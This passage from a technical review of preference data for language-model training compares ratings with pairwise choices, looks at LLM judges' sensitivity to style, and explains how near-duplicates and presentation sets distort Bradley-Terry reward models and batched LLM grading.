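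To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues turned each pair of ratings into a win for the higher-rated response, or a tie if the ratings were equal.

| Ratings compared with choices | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in only one | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The team counted the last two rows as inconsistent, a total of 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for the model. In most of these pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Two responses that both score 5 can still differ slightly in quality, so a tie in the ratings doesn't contradict a choice. The order reversed only in pairs with opposite winners, which made up 14% of the human pairs, or about a third of those that had a winner in both formats.

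The model was instructed to reason step by step before giving a rating, but to print only its answer when choosing between responses. Some of the disagreement in its figures may come from this difference.

### What chance and repeat labelling would give

Two unrelated sets of labels would still agree sometimes. With the proportions of ties and wins in the human data, they would agree on about a third of pairs:

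$$0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 \approx 0.33$$

The three terms are for ties, wins for the first response and wins for the second. Actual agreement was 40.6%. For the model, actual agreement was 42%, compared with 38% expected by chance.

Agreement between the human ratings and the human choices is close to chance, but workers using the same format didn't agree much either. Bansal and colleagues compared the majority choice of three workers with the choice of a fourth, giving full credit for the same label and half credit when only one of the two was a tie. The workers' agreement was 62.7%. The ratings and choices gave the same label for 40.6% of pairs, and only one of the two was a tie for another 45.0%, so their agreement by the same rule was 63.1%. Chance would give about 56%. By this measure, the ratings agreed with the choices about as well as workers'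 choices agreed with each other.

The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because one worker's choice is noisier than the combined choice of three. A full repeat of the pairwise task would probably have exceeded 62.7%. Even so, ordinary noise could account for much of the headline figure of 59.4%.

The ratings were noisy as well. The fourth worker's rating differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average. The average gap between the two responses' ratings was 1.58 points when both formats gave the same winner and 1.28 points when they gave opposite winners. The smaller gap is not much more than the difference between raters, and close pairs like these are the most likely to flip if people label them again. Bansal and colleagues agree that the responses in inconsistent pairs were close in quality, but think people then rely on different qualities in each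 format.

Bansal and colleagues' most useful test for set effects kept the same scale and changed only whether raters saw the responses separately or together. Raters saw both responses on one screen and scored each from 1 to 7. Over 500 comparisons, the results were inconsistent with the separate ratings 58% of the time. This is strong evidence that seeing the second response changes the label only if separate ratings are reliable. Bansal and colleagues report no second round of separate ratings, which might have disagreed with the first almost as often. They also don't say who these raters were.

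Bansal and colleagues also asked some workers to explain their labels. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that mentioned each of two people only once. The first response was short and had no blank, and the second was a long story that broke most of the rules. Rated alone, the first response got a 4 and the story got a 2, but two of the three workers who compared them preferred the story. One wrote that the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

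This fits the evaluability theory, since a broken rule is easy to spot in a single response and dullness is more obvious next to a livelier one. Here, comparison also favoured the response that followed its instructions less well. Bansal and colleagues summarise their results differently, saying that people gave denser responses higher ratings when judging them alone but preferred accurate ones in pairs. There are too few explanations to establish which qualities generally count for more when responses are compared.

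### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 graduate students label responses in both formats, using 720 pairs from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. In one task, the students rated each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, they chose between the two responses or marked no preference. Two students labelled each pair.

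| Labels compared | Same result | No opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One student's ratings and choices | 60% | 88% |
| Two students' ratings | 54% | 86% |
| Two students' choices | 59% | 81% |

An individual student's ratings and side-by-side choices agreed with each other slightly more often than two different students' labels in the same format did. The ratings and choices had opposite winners in 12% of cases, close to the 14% among Bansal and colleagues' workers.

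Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats measure related but different things. They may be right, but they didn't have students repeat either task, so it isn't clear how often students would have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same. The "single" ratings also weren't fully separate, because each student rated both responses to a prompt and might have remembered the first when rating the second. This would make the formats look more alike than they are.

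They also found that the pairs students disagreed about most when rating had little overlap with the pairs they disagreed about most when choosing. But with only two labels per pair, much of the disagreement could be due to chance, and chance disagreements wouldn't tend to recur on the same pairs. Their clearest practical result is that choices were no more reliable than ratings, although developers often prefer choices because they think they are more reliable.

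NVIDIA's data help to separate the effect of the rating scale from the effect of whether responses are shown alone or side by side. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used the same annotators who produced the HelpSteer2 ratings. They saw a prompt with two responses, rated each response, and then said which was better and by how much. Both responses were visible throughout, so only the scale changed.

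The difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the annotators' preference. When the ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. This supports the view that many ties occur because the rating scale is too coarse to record small differences, not because annotators change their minds.

The high correlation is partly a result of the procedure, because a person who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to say the second is better. The team also filtered the judgements in the same way as for HelpSteer3-Preference. Without this filtering, agreement between annotators on preferences was only moderate.

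The rating scale itself therefore seems to create many ties but few reversals, at least when people give both labels in one sitting. The reversals in the other two studies could come from seeing the second response or from noise. To separate these causes, researchers would need the same people to rate the responses alone twice and side by side once. If the side-by-side ratings differed from the ratings made alone more than the two rounds of ratings made alone differed from each other, the extra difference would come from seeing the responses together.

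### Models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels to train two reward models, one on ratings and the other on choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula for the choices. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People then compared the selected responses with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate over a random Alpaca-7B response, in percentage points.

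| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing within pairs | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating each response alone | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A developer would conclude that choices make much better training data if they tested with pairs, but would see almost no difference if they tested with ratings, since a 0.7-point gap could easily arise by chance with 553 prompts.

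A reward model seems to do better when people judge its picks in the same format used to collect its training labels, and label noise can't easily explain this. If this pattern is real, people favor somewhat different responses when they rate them alone than when they compare them side by side. The human evidence comes mostly from the 5.9-point gap in the first row, but the same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge.

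The training formula doesn't seem to be the cause. In one check, the team turned the ratings into winners and losers and trained both reward models with Bradley-Terry. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged the responses each reward model picked. When GPT-3.5 Turbo chose within pairs, the picks of the model trained on choices won 47.3% of the time, and those of the model trained on ratings won 45%. When it rated responses alone, the figures were 42% and 46%. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so the reward models could have learned quirks of its two sets of instructions.

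The label format mattered less in NVIDIA's data. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7. The choice model reached that score only when its training included how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which leaves that out, scored 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on choices raised the score to 93.7, so each kind of label seems to add some information. NVIDIA's annotators saw both responses before giving either kind of label, so these results don't conflict with those of Bansal and colleagues.

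### Model judges and superficial features

Developers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features of a response influence these judges more when they compare two responses than when they rate each one alone. They used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families and three features: an assertive tone, wordy and complicated language, and flattery.

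In their first experiment, each prompt came with formatting rules that a program could check. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all the rules, then restyled them without breaking any. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie. When the judges scored responses separately, the original and the restyled version tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When the judges compared the two versions side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties, and they tended to favour the restyled version.

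The second experiment used ordinary requests from MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions. The researchers took the response that a judge had ranked lower and had another model restyle it without changing the facts. The verdict flipped in about 35% of pairs when the judge saw the responses side by side, but in only about 9% when it scored each one separately. The three features had almost the same effect. The experiment included no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some flips may have come from clearer writing.

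Tripathi and colleagues also tested the judges on responses that broke one, two or three formatting rules, because a judge that gave nearly every response the same score would be unaffected by flattery but useless. Before any restyling, the larger judges could usually identify the correct response both in pairs and with separate scores, especially when the other response broke several rules. When the faulty response was restyled to be more assertive, their accuracy dropped sharply in pairs but barely changed with separate scores.

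This is good evidence for separate scoring when a judge can check each response against explicit rules. Evaluability theory also predicts that separate scoring will work well in such cases. A missing fact would be a harder test, because a judge might notice it only by comparing responses.

The researchers also made responses from the three lowest-ranked chatbots on MT-Bench more assertive. These chatbots then rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, but less in one based on separate scores.

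Another test measured whether changing a third response affects how judges rank the other two. Two Llama 3 judges ranked responses A, B and C, then A, B and D. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), replacing C with D shouldn't change which of A and B ranks higher. When the third response was shown last, the order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger one. These rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when it was shown first, so part of the effect depends on position. Some of the reversals may be noise, because Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the judges reversed A and B when they ranked the same three responses twice.

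### Which format is closer to what users want

Users normally see one response, so separate ratings match their situation better. A labeller who sees two responses may choose between them based on a difference that a user who saw only one wouldn't notice. If one response gives eight examples and the other gives twelve, the labeller may prefer the longer list, while a user would be equally happy with either.

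Research on happiness gives this argument some support. Hsee and Zhang proposed in 2004 that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter once they have only one of them. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. In the first experiment, people who compared scenarios overestimated the difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies of a book, but not differences in kind. By analogy, comparing AI responses might exaggerate the value of a few extra examples but not the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

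Rating responses side by side can expose problems that users wouldn't notice in the one response they get. Someone who buys the tidy dictionary may be satisfied until they look up a word it doesn't have. A confident answer about a drug can likewise please a user who doesn't know that it leaves out a dangerous interaction. A labeller who sees only that answer would rate it highly, because they have no more information than the user. A second answer that mentions the interaction gives the labeller information the user would want. Machine translation researchers have also tried side-by-side rating, to make scores more consistent.

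Users compare responses even when a chatbot shows them only one at a time. They ask for another answer, try a different chatbot, or remember a better earlier reply. They may also discover later that the advice was wrong, which neither single nor side-by-side ratings capture.

Side-by-side ratings seem more useful for judging accuracy and completeness, because another answer can expose a fault. For tone, length and flattery, separate ratings seem safer, since a comparison may exaggerate differences that would matter little to a user. Hsee's CD player experiment suggests that raters who see only one response could judge accuracy and completeness better if they knew what good and bad answers to the question usually contain.

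## A reward model that learned the wrong preference from four-way choices

In all the experiments so far, other items changed how people judged an answer. But a reward model can learn the wrong preference even when every judgement is sound. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when people choose one response from three or more and some of the responses are near-duplicates, saying virtually the same thing in different words.

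### How near-duplicates split the vote

Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and nobody cares which version of their preferred kind they get. Each person chooses one of three responses. A1 and A2 are near-duplicates of the kind the majority wants, and B is the kind the minority wants. The majority splits evenly between A1 and A2, so 30% of people choose A1, 30% choose A2 and 40% choose B.

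These choices are sensible, but they violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). People would favour A1 over B by 60 to 40 if they saw only those two, but they favour B over A1 by 40 to 30 when A2 is also shown.

The standard training formula assumes IIA, so it looks for scores that satisfy

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{2e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = 0.3 \qquad \frac{e^{r_B}}{2e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = 0.4$$

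Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$e^{r_B - r_A} = \frac{4}{3} \qquad r_B - r_A = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

The reward model therefore scores the minority's response higher. It predicts that B would beat A1 in 57% of direct comparisons, but the true figure is 40%. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are already exact. If the same people had compared only A1 and B, the fitted gap would have been $\ln(2/3)$, or about −0.41, which correctly favours A1.

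The damage to the policy depends on how strongly training penalises it for moving away from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the formula for an ideal training run, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting model gives the majority's kind of answer 80% of the time, a reward gap of $\ln(4/3)$ in favour of the minority's kind lowers that to 75% when $\beta$ is 1, and to 18% when $\beta$ is 10. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the penalty has less effect as the dataset grows, so with enough data and more than two options per screen, the policy almost always produced what the minority wanted. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on preference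 labels without a separate reward model, failed in the same way.

### When the majority loses

Xu and colleagues also worked out a general condition for this failure. Suppose each screen has $k$ responses, and the model that writes them produces the majority's kind with probability $q$. Screens where all the responses are of one kind carry no information about which kind people prefer. On the remaining screens, the majority's kind makes up on average this share of the responses:

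$$F = \frac{q - q^k}{1 - q^k - (1-q)^k}$$

If the majority is a smaller share of the population than $F$, the reward model gives the majority's preferred kind of answer the lower score. If both kinds had equal scores, every response on a screen would be equally likely to be the favourite, and the majority's kind would win in proportion to its share of the responses shown. If it wins less often than that, the formula has to give it a lower score.

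For four responses and a model that produces the majority's kind 80% of the time,

$$F = \frac{0.8 - 0.4096}{1 - 0.4096 - 0.0016} = \frac{0.3904}{0.5888} \approx 0.66$$

A 60% majority therefore loses. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

| Responses per screen | Majority needed if the model produces its kind 80% of the time | Majority needed if the model produces its kind 95% of the time |
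|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 66% | 73% |
| 9 | 77% | 86% |

When people choose between two responses, the majority's preference wins whatever the model produces, since any share above half is enough. With larger sets, the share needed to win rises as the model gets better at producing what the majority wants, because more of the responses shown together are then near-duplicates that split the majority's votes. If a developer collects four-way choices in rounds, with a better policy each time, later rounds could undo what earlier ones achieved.

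The condition assumes an extreme form of disagreement, in which each person belongs to one of two groups and is indifferent between versions of the same answer. At the other extreme, people might differ only in their random reactions to each response, and their reactions to similar responses would be unrelated. If these reactions follow the right distribution, IIA holds exactly and the formula makes no error. Real labellers are presumably somewhere in between. Someone who likes short answers will like most short answers, but may still have a favourite among them.

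Developers have used the vulnerable format. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four pieces of text and fitted the reward model with exactly this formula. Showing four options made better use of the time people spent reading the prompt. The team noted that similar outputs played a large role in training, because one model wrote all the options. Even the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four only about 60% of the time, though this could be due to noise as well as lasting differences in taste. They didn't test for vote splitting. Xu and colleagues give another example, in which software suggests several replies to a customer-service agent and then learns from the one the agent sends.

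### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether a real reward model makes this error, using the single question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected responses from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both answered no, but GPT-3.5's answers were usually shorter, while GPT-4's tended to add background, such as Oppenheimer's work on the Manhattan Project.

One training set had 800 pairs of responses, each with one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges. For a random 30% of judgements, it was instructed to act as someone who wanted a concise answer, and for the rest as someone trying to learn about the question. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether it saw two responses or four.

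If 30% of judges choose the GPT-3.5 response when it is paired with one GPT-4 response, then under IIA only 12.5% should choose it when it is shown with three. The share stayed at about 30%, and a model that assumes IIA can fit that only by giving GPT-3.5's responses a higher score.

The researchers trained a reward model built on the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, it predicted the judge's choice about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. That accuracy is about the highest possible, because 30% of the judgements favoured concise answers. After training on sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

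The steady 70% means that the extra responses did not change which kind of answer the judge favoured, so the error must have come from the fitting.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Xu and colleagues say that other questions gave similar results, but they report figures for only one, and no people took part. Every screen also showed three GPT-4 answers and one of the other kind, so GPT-4's answers needed more than 75% of the choices to get the higher score, and they got 70%. If 80% of the judgements had favoured them, the same four-way training should have produced the right order. The two kinds of answer also differed in an obvious way, so the reward model could easily learn to treat all the short ones alike. With varied prompts and less distinct groups, the votes would split less cleanly.

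### Whether rankings avoid the problem

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust, but they don't test this. In the example with A1, A2 and B, it makes no difference. Someone who picks A1 produces two comparisons, A1 over A2 and A1 over B, but someone who picks A2 produces no comparison between A1 and B, even though they also prefer A1 to B. Overall, A1 beats B 30 times for every 40 times it loses, and the fitted gap is the same $\ln(4/3)$ in B's favour. The thresholds in the table above don't change either.

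A full ranking supplies the missing comparison. The 60% who want the first kind of answer rank both A1 and A2 above B, and the other 40% rank B above both.

| Data from 100 people | A1 over B | B over A1 | Fitted score of A1 minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pick from three | – | – | −0.29 |
| The same pick turned into pairs | 30 | 40 | −0.29 |
| A full ranking turned into pairs | 60 | 40 | +0.41 |
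| A1 and B shown alone | 60 | 40 | +0.41 |

Adding more versions of A doesn't change the third row, because it doesn't affect how anyone ranks A1 against B. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT contractors ranked every response on the screen, which in this respect is safer than picking one favourite from the same set.

This protection depends on people ranking the lower places carefully. If they choose a favourite and then order the other two at random, the 30% who put A2 first rank A1 above B only half the time. A1 then beats B in 45% of rankings, and the reward model again scores B higher. Someone ranking nine long responses may well lose patience and order the last few carelessly.

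A choice among several responses can reveal more than a choice between two. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, choosing the best of three reveals almost everything about how preferences vary across a population, which pairwise choices can't do. To use that information, a developer needs a formula that accounts for near-duplicate responses.

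### What happens to an unrecorded presentation set

Pairwise training avoids vote splitting, but it still combines labels that people gave under different conditions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include who the annotator was and which criterion they used.

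They proved that a reward model trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula orders responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that dates from the 18th century. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the $N$ responses in the pool, counting a comparison with itself as a tie:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

Each probability here is itself an average over the hidden context.

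Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the reward model underestimates how often a response wins, raising that response's score improves the fit. At the best fit, every response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the response that wins more often on average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. The original result also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

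An average of wins doesn't reflect how much each win matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. For the other students, hearing about the grant could decide whether they can afford college. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant, and the chatbot stops mentioning it.

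The presentation set fits Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition of hidden context, though they don't discuss it. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons when the other responses on the screen are short, and in 40% when the others are long. If half the labels come from each kind of screen, A wins 55% of the time overall and gets the higher score. If 80% come from screens with long responses, A wins only 46% and B gets the higher score. The order therefore depends on the mix of screens the developer used, even though people's judgments on each kind of screen haven't changed.

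Some set effects would cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model generally still orders responses by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response's value independently. A set effect that usually favours one style of answer doesn't meet this condition.

The effects of presentation sets may also be harder to average out than differences between annotators. A developer can assign annotators to pairs at random, so that every response gets a similar mix of judges. But the set often depends on the response itself. For example, if the policy improves each round, later responses appear alongside stronger ones. Two responses can then have win rates that average over quite different sets.

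A better algorithm can't reliably recover information that is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for data that doesn't identify the annotators. The same problem arises with sets of items shown together. A 55% win rate could come from two equally common kinds of screen with rates of 70% and 40%, or from a rate of 55% on every screen.

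A developer can look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. They used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness labels, and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness labels. This fell to 53% when the model trained on both with no record of which was which. A similar drop might be a sign of strong set effects, but ordinary disagreement between people could also cause it.

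### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

The Borda result also means that near-duplicates can distort preference data even when every screen shows only two responses, though in a different way from vote splitting. A response's score depends on its average performance against the whole pool, so adding versions of one response can change the scores of the others. Halpern and colleagues expect pools with near-duplicates to be common, because a language model tends to give a few main answers to a prompt in many different wordings. The number of versions of each answer in the data depends largely on chance and filtering.

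Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give a formal definition of what it would take to avoid this. They represent each response as a point in space, using an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about. Suppose a developer adds a new response $x'$ very close to an existing response $x$. Training is robust to near-duplicates if, for any tolerance $\delta$, there is some distance $\epsilon$ such that whenever $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$,

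$$|r_{\text{new}}(x) - r_{\text{new}}(x')| \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |r_{\text{new}}(y) - r_{\text{old}}(y)| \le \delta \text{ for every existing response } y$$

In other words, the two versions get almost the same score, and no existing score changes much. The definition applies only when the data reflects people's true win rates. In a small dataset, comparisons with a near-duplicate can add useful evidence, and the scores should then change.

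Standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test even when the new response is an exact copy. In Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample, three groups, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, rank responses A, B and C differently. The last two columns give each response's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself or its copy as a tie.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Average after adding a copy of C |
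|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| B | 36% | – | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| C | 55% | 36% | – | 47% | 48% |

B does well against C and A doesn't, so the copy of C gives B another easy opponent and A another difficult one. B moves into first place, although 64% of people still prefer A to B. Asking people to rank all four responses wouldn't prevent this, because the rankings would produce the same win rates. A reversal like this needs at least three kinds of response, since no number of copies could reverse the order of A and B if they were the only two in the pool.

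*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a similar reversal in a trained policy, using synthetic preferences. When trained on two options, the policy almost always produced the one the majority preferred, but it switched to the other when the researchers added a third.

Some training methods can fail even with pairwise comparisons and only two kinds of response. Xu and colleagues examined inclusive learning, which trains a policy so that its probabilities reflect how many people prefer each response. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first kind of answer, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer the second kind, which has 100. When the two kinds are compared, the first wins 60% of the time, so training makes each of its wordings 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. But the second kind has ten times as many wordings, so the policy gives the majority's answer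 only 15 times out of 115, or 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that this would favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to give near-duplicates less weight. Each response gets a weight $w$ equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The training loss for a comparison is then multiplied by the weights of both responses:

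$$-\sum_{x,\,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \text{ over } y)\,\log\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

The full version also includes a small penalty on large scores, weighted in the same way.

The paper's illustration of the weights is a square with responses at three of its corners. The response at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate just to its left reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395. Together the two have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two responses lose only a little. In the example with A, B and C, if C and its copy shared C's original weight equally, the average win rates would return to 53%, 50% and 47%, and A would be back in first place.

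Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method meets their definition of robustness. They then tested it on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played the annotators. Each description focused on food, art or romance, and three groups of simulated annotators ranked these topics in the same circular pattern as in the counterexample. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. When the researchers added restaurant descriptions, which nearly duplicate the food descriptions, the topic with the highest average score under standard training changed from romance to art. With the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same.

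They designed this population to produce the problem, and say the study doesn't show how common it is. Ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably mix the three topics. Evidence from voting suggests that near-duplicates often do little harm. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested several voting rules on existing datasets, and all the rules met a weak version of the requirement for more than 90% of pairs of candidates. But election candidates don't come from one language model that can produce dozens of versions of the same answer.

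The weighted method requires extra computation and some difficult decisions. For the Paris study, the researchers estimated the weights for a single prompt by drawing 100,000 random points and finding the closest response to each. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but preference datasets often compare each response only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses to address this, but the developer then has to decide how to group them.

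The developer also has to choose an embedding, a measure of distance and the space of possible responses. The Paris result held under two choices of space. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of deciding which responses count as close. An odd response far from all the others can get a large weight because it has no neighbours, even if no sensible model would produce anything like it.

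The proof also assumes that people's preferences change gradually with distance in the embedding space. A working program and a copy with one serious bug could have almost identical embeddings, and the method would then give less weight to the comparisons that teach a reward model to tell them apart.

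## Language models that grade answers in batches

Language models now supply many labels that people used to give, including text coding that once needed teams of human coders (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*). Every request to a model repeats the same instructions, so users often save money by putting many items in one prompt and asking for a label for each. The items in a prompt then form a presentation set that suits experiments, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the items in a new order, or keep one item and replace its neighbours, and the model has no memory of the earlier run.

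### How UltraFeedback scored its responses

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a large public preference dataset, from 63,967 prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each prompt. GPT-4 then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The team gave it all four responses to a prompt at once to keep its standard from varying between runs.

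GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response with an overall score, seeing one response at a time. The team trained a reward model on each kind of score, adding the same human preference data to both. Averaged over four test sets, the model trained on scores given together predicted people's choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the other model. Most of the gap came from one test set, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 benefited from having other responses to refer to. But GPT-4 also gave four separate scores when it saw responses together and a single overall score when it saw them one at a time, which could equally explain the gap.

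Scoring the four responses to the same prompt together is fairly safe if a developer compares them only with each other, since a shift shared by all four cancels out. The shift remains in the labels when a grading prompt contains unrelated items and each label has to be interpreted independently.

### The same item in different batches

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested that second situation. They gave models 2,000 items for each of three tasks: grading how harmful a social media comment is, grading a student's short science answer against a reference answer, and guessing a customer's star rating from a review. They turned each grade into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the student's answer is fully correct or whether the review has at least four stars. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone, then three more times in batches of 25,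 with the items randomly regrouped each time.

One student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. The model Qwen3-4B marked this correct when it graded the answer alone and in one of three batches, but only partly correct in the other two. In one of those two, it gave "partly correct" a probability of almost 100%.

The table shows how many decisions changed when the items moved to new random batches. Each figure in brackets is the largest effect from a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instruction or renaming the items from "c0" to "m0".

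| Model | Harmful comments | Student answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |

Chance can't explain much of this, because the models always chose the most likely next word, and running the same prompts one at a time changed only 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions on the first two tasks.

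Star ratings are easier to guess than the other grades, and few reviews are close to the line between three and four stars. The rating itself still changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, usually to a neighbouring rating on the same side of that line. A developer who trained on the ratings instead of the decisions would therefore see much more instability.

Larger models did somewhat better. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the first two tasks. But size seems to help more with trivial changes to the prompt than with batching. In an earlier run on harmful comments, renaming the items changed 24% of decisions for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1% for one with 8 billion. Moving from single items to batches changed 24% of decisions for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

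These models are all small compared with the best ones in late 2026, which may be more or less sensitive to batching. Xie and Alanwar report one result from a closed model, which moderated Chinese comments in batches of 16. Batching changed 9% and 11% of its decisions on two test sets, while rerunning the same batches changed less than 2%.

### Why accuracy checks miss it

Xie and Alanwar measured agreement with human labels by AUROC, the chance that a model grades a random positive item above a random negative one, counting ties as half. On the two ambiguous tasks, batching changed the five main models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010, which most developers would accept.

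Accuracy can stay the same while a model gets different items wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of wrong decisions in two runs, and $e_{12}$ is the share of items that are wrong in both, then

$$\text{share of decisions that change} = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12}$$

Suppose a model gets 25% of all items wrong in each of two runs, but only 18% of all items wrong in both. Its accuracy is 75% in each run, yet 14% of its decisions change between them.

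AUROC also does not measure a shift that moves every grade in the same direction. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

### How a small shift changes many decisions

Suppose each item has a hidden score, and the model decides "yes" when the score is above a threshold. Most of the variation in scores comes from differences between items, but a share $D$ comes from the batch. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, two independent batches give an item different decisions with probability

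$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

A batch effect that accounts for 1% of the variance therefore changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%. Since a tenfold increase in variance only about triples the number of changes, even a very small effect changes a noticeable share of decisions.

The square root appears because only items near the threshold can change sides. How many are near enough depends on how far a batch typically moves a score, which is the square root of the variance due to batches. If batches account for 1% of the variance, they typically move a score by a tenth of the overall spread. Fewer decisions change if the threshold is further from the median, where there are fewer items. At one standard deviation from the median, the share of decisions that change falls from 4.5% to about 2.7%.

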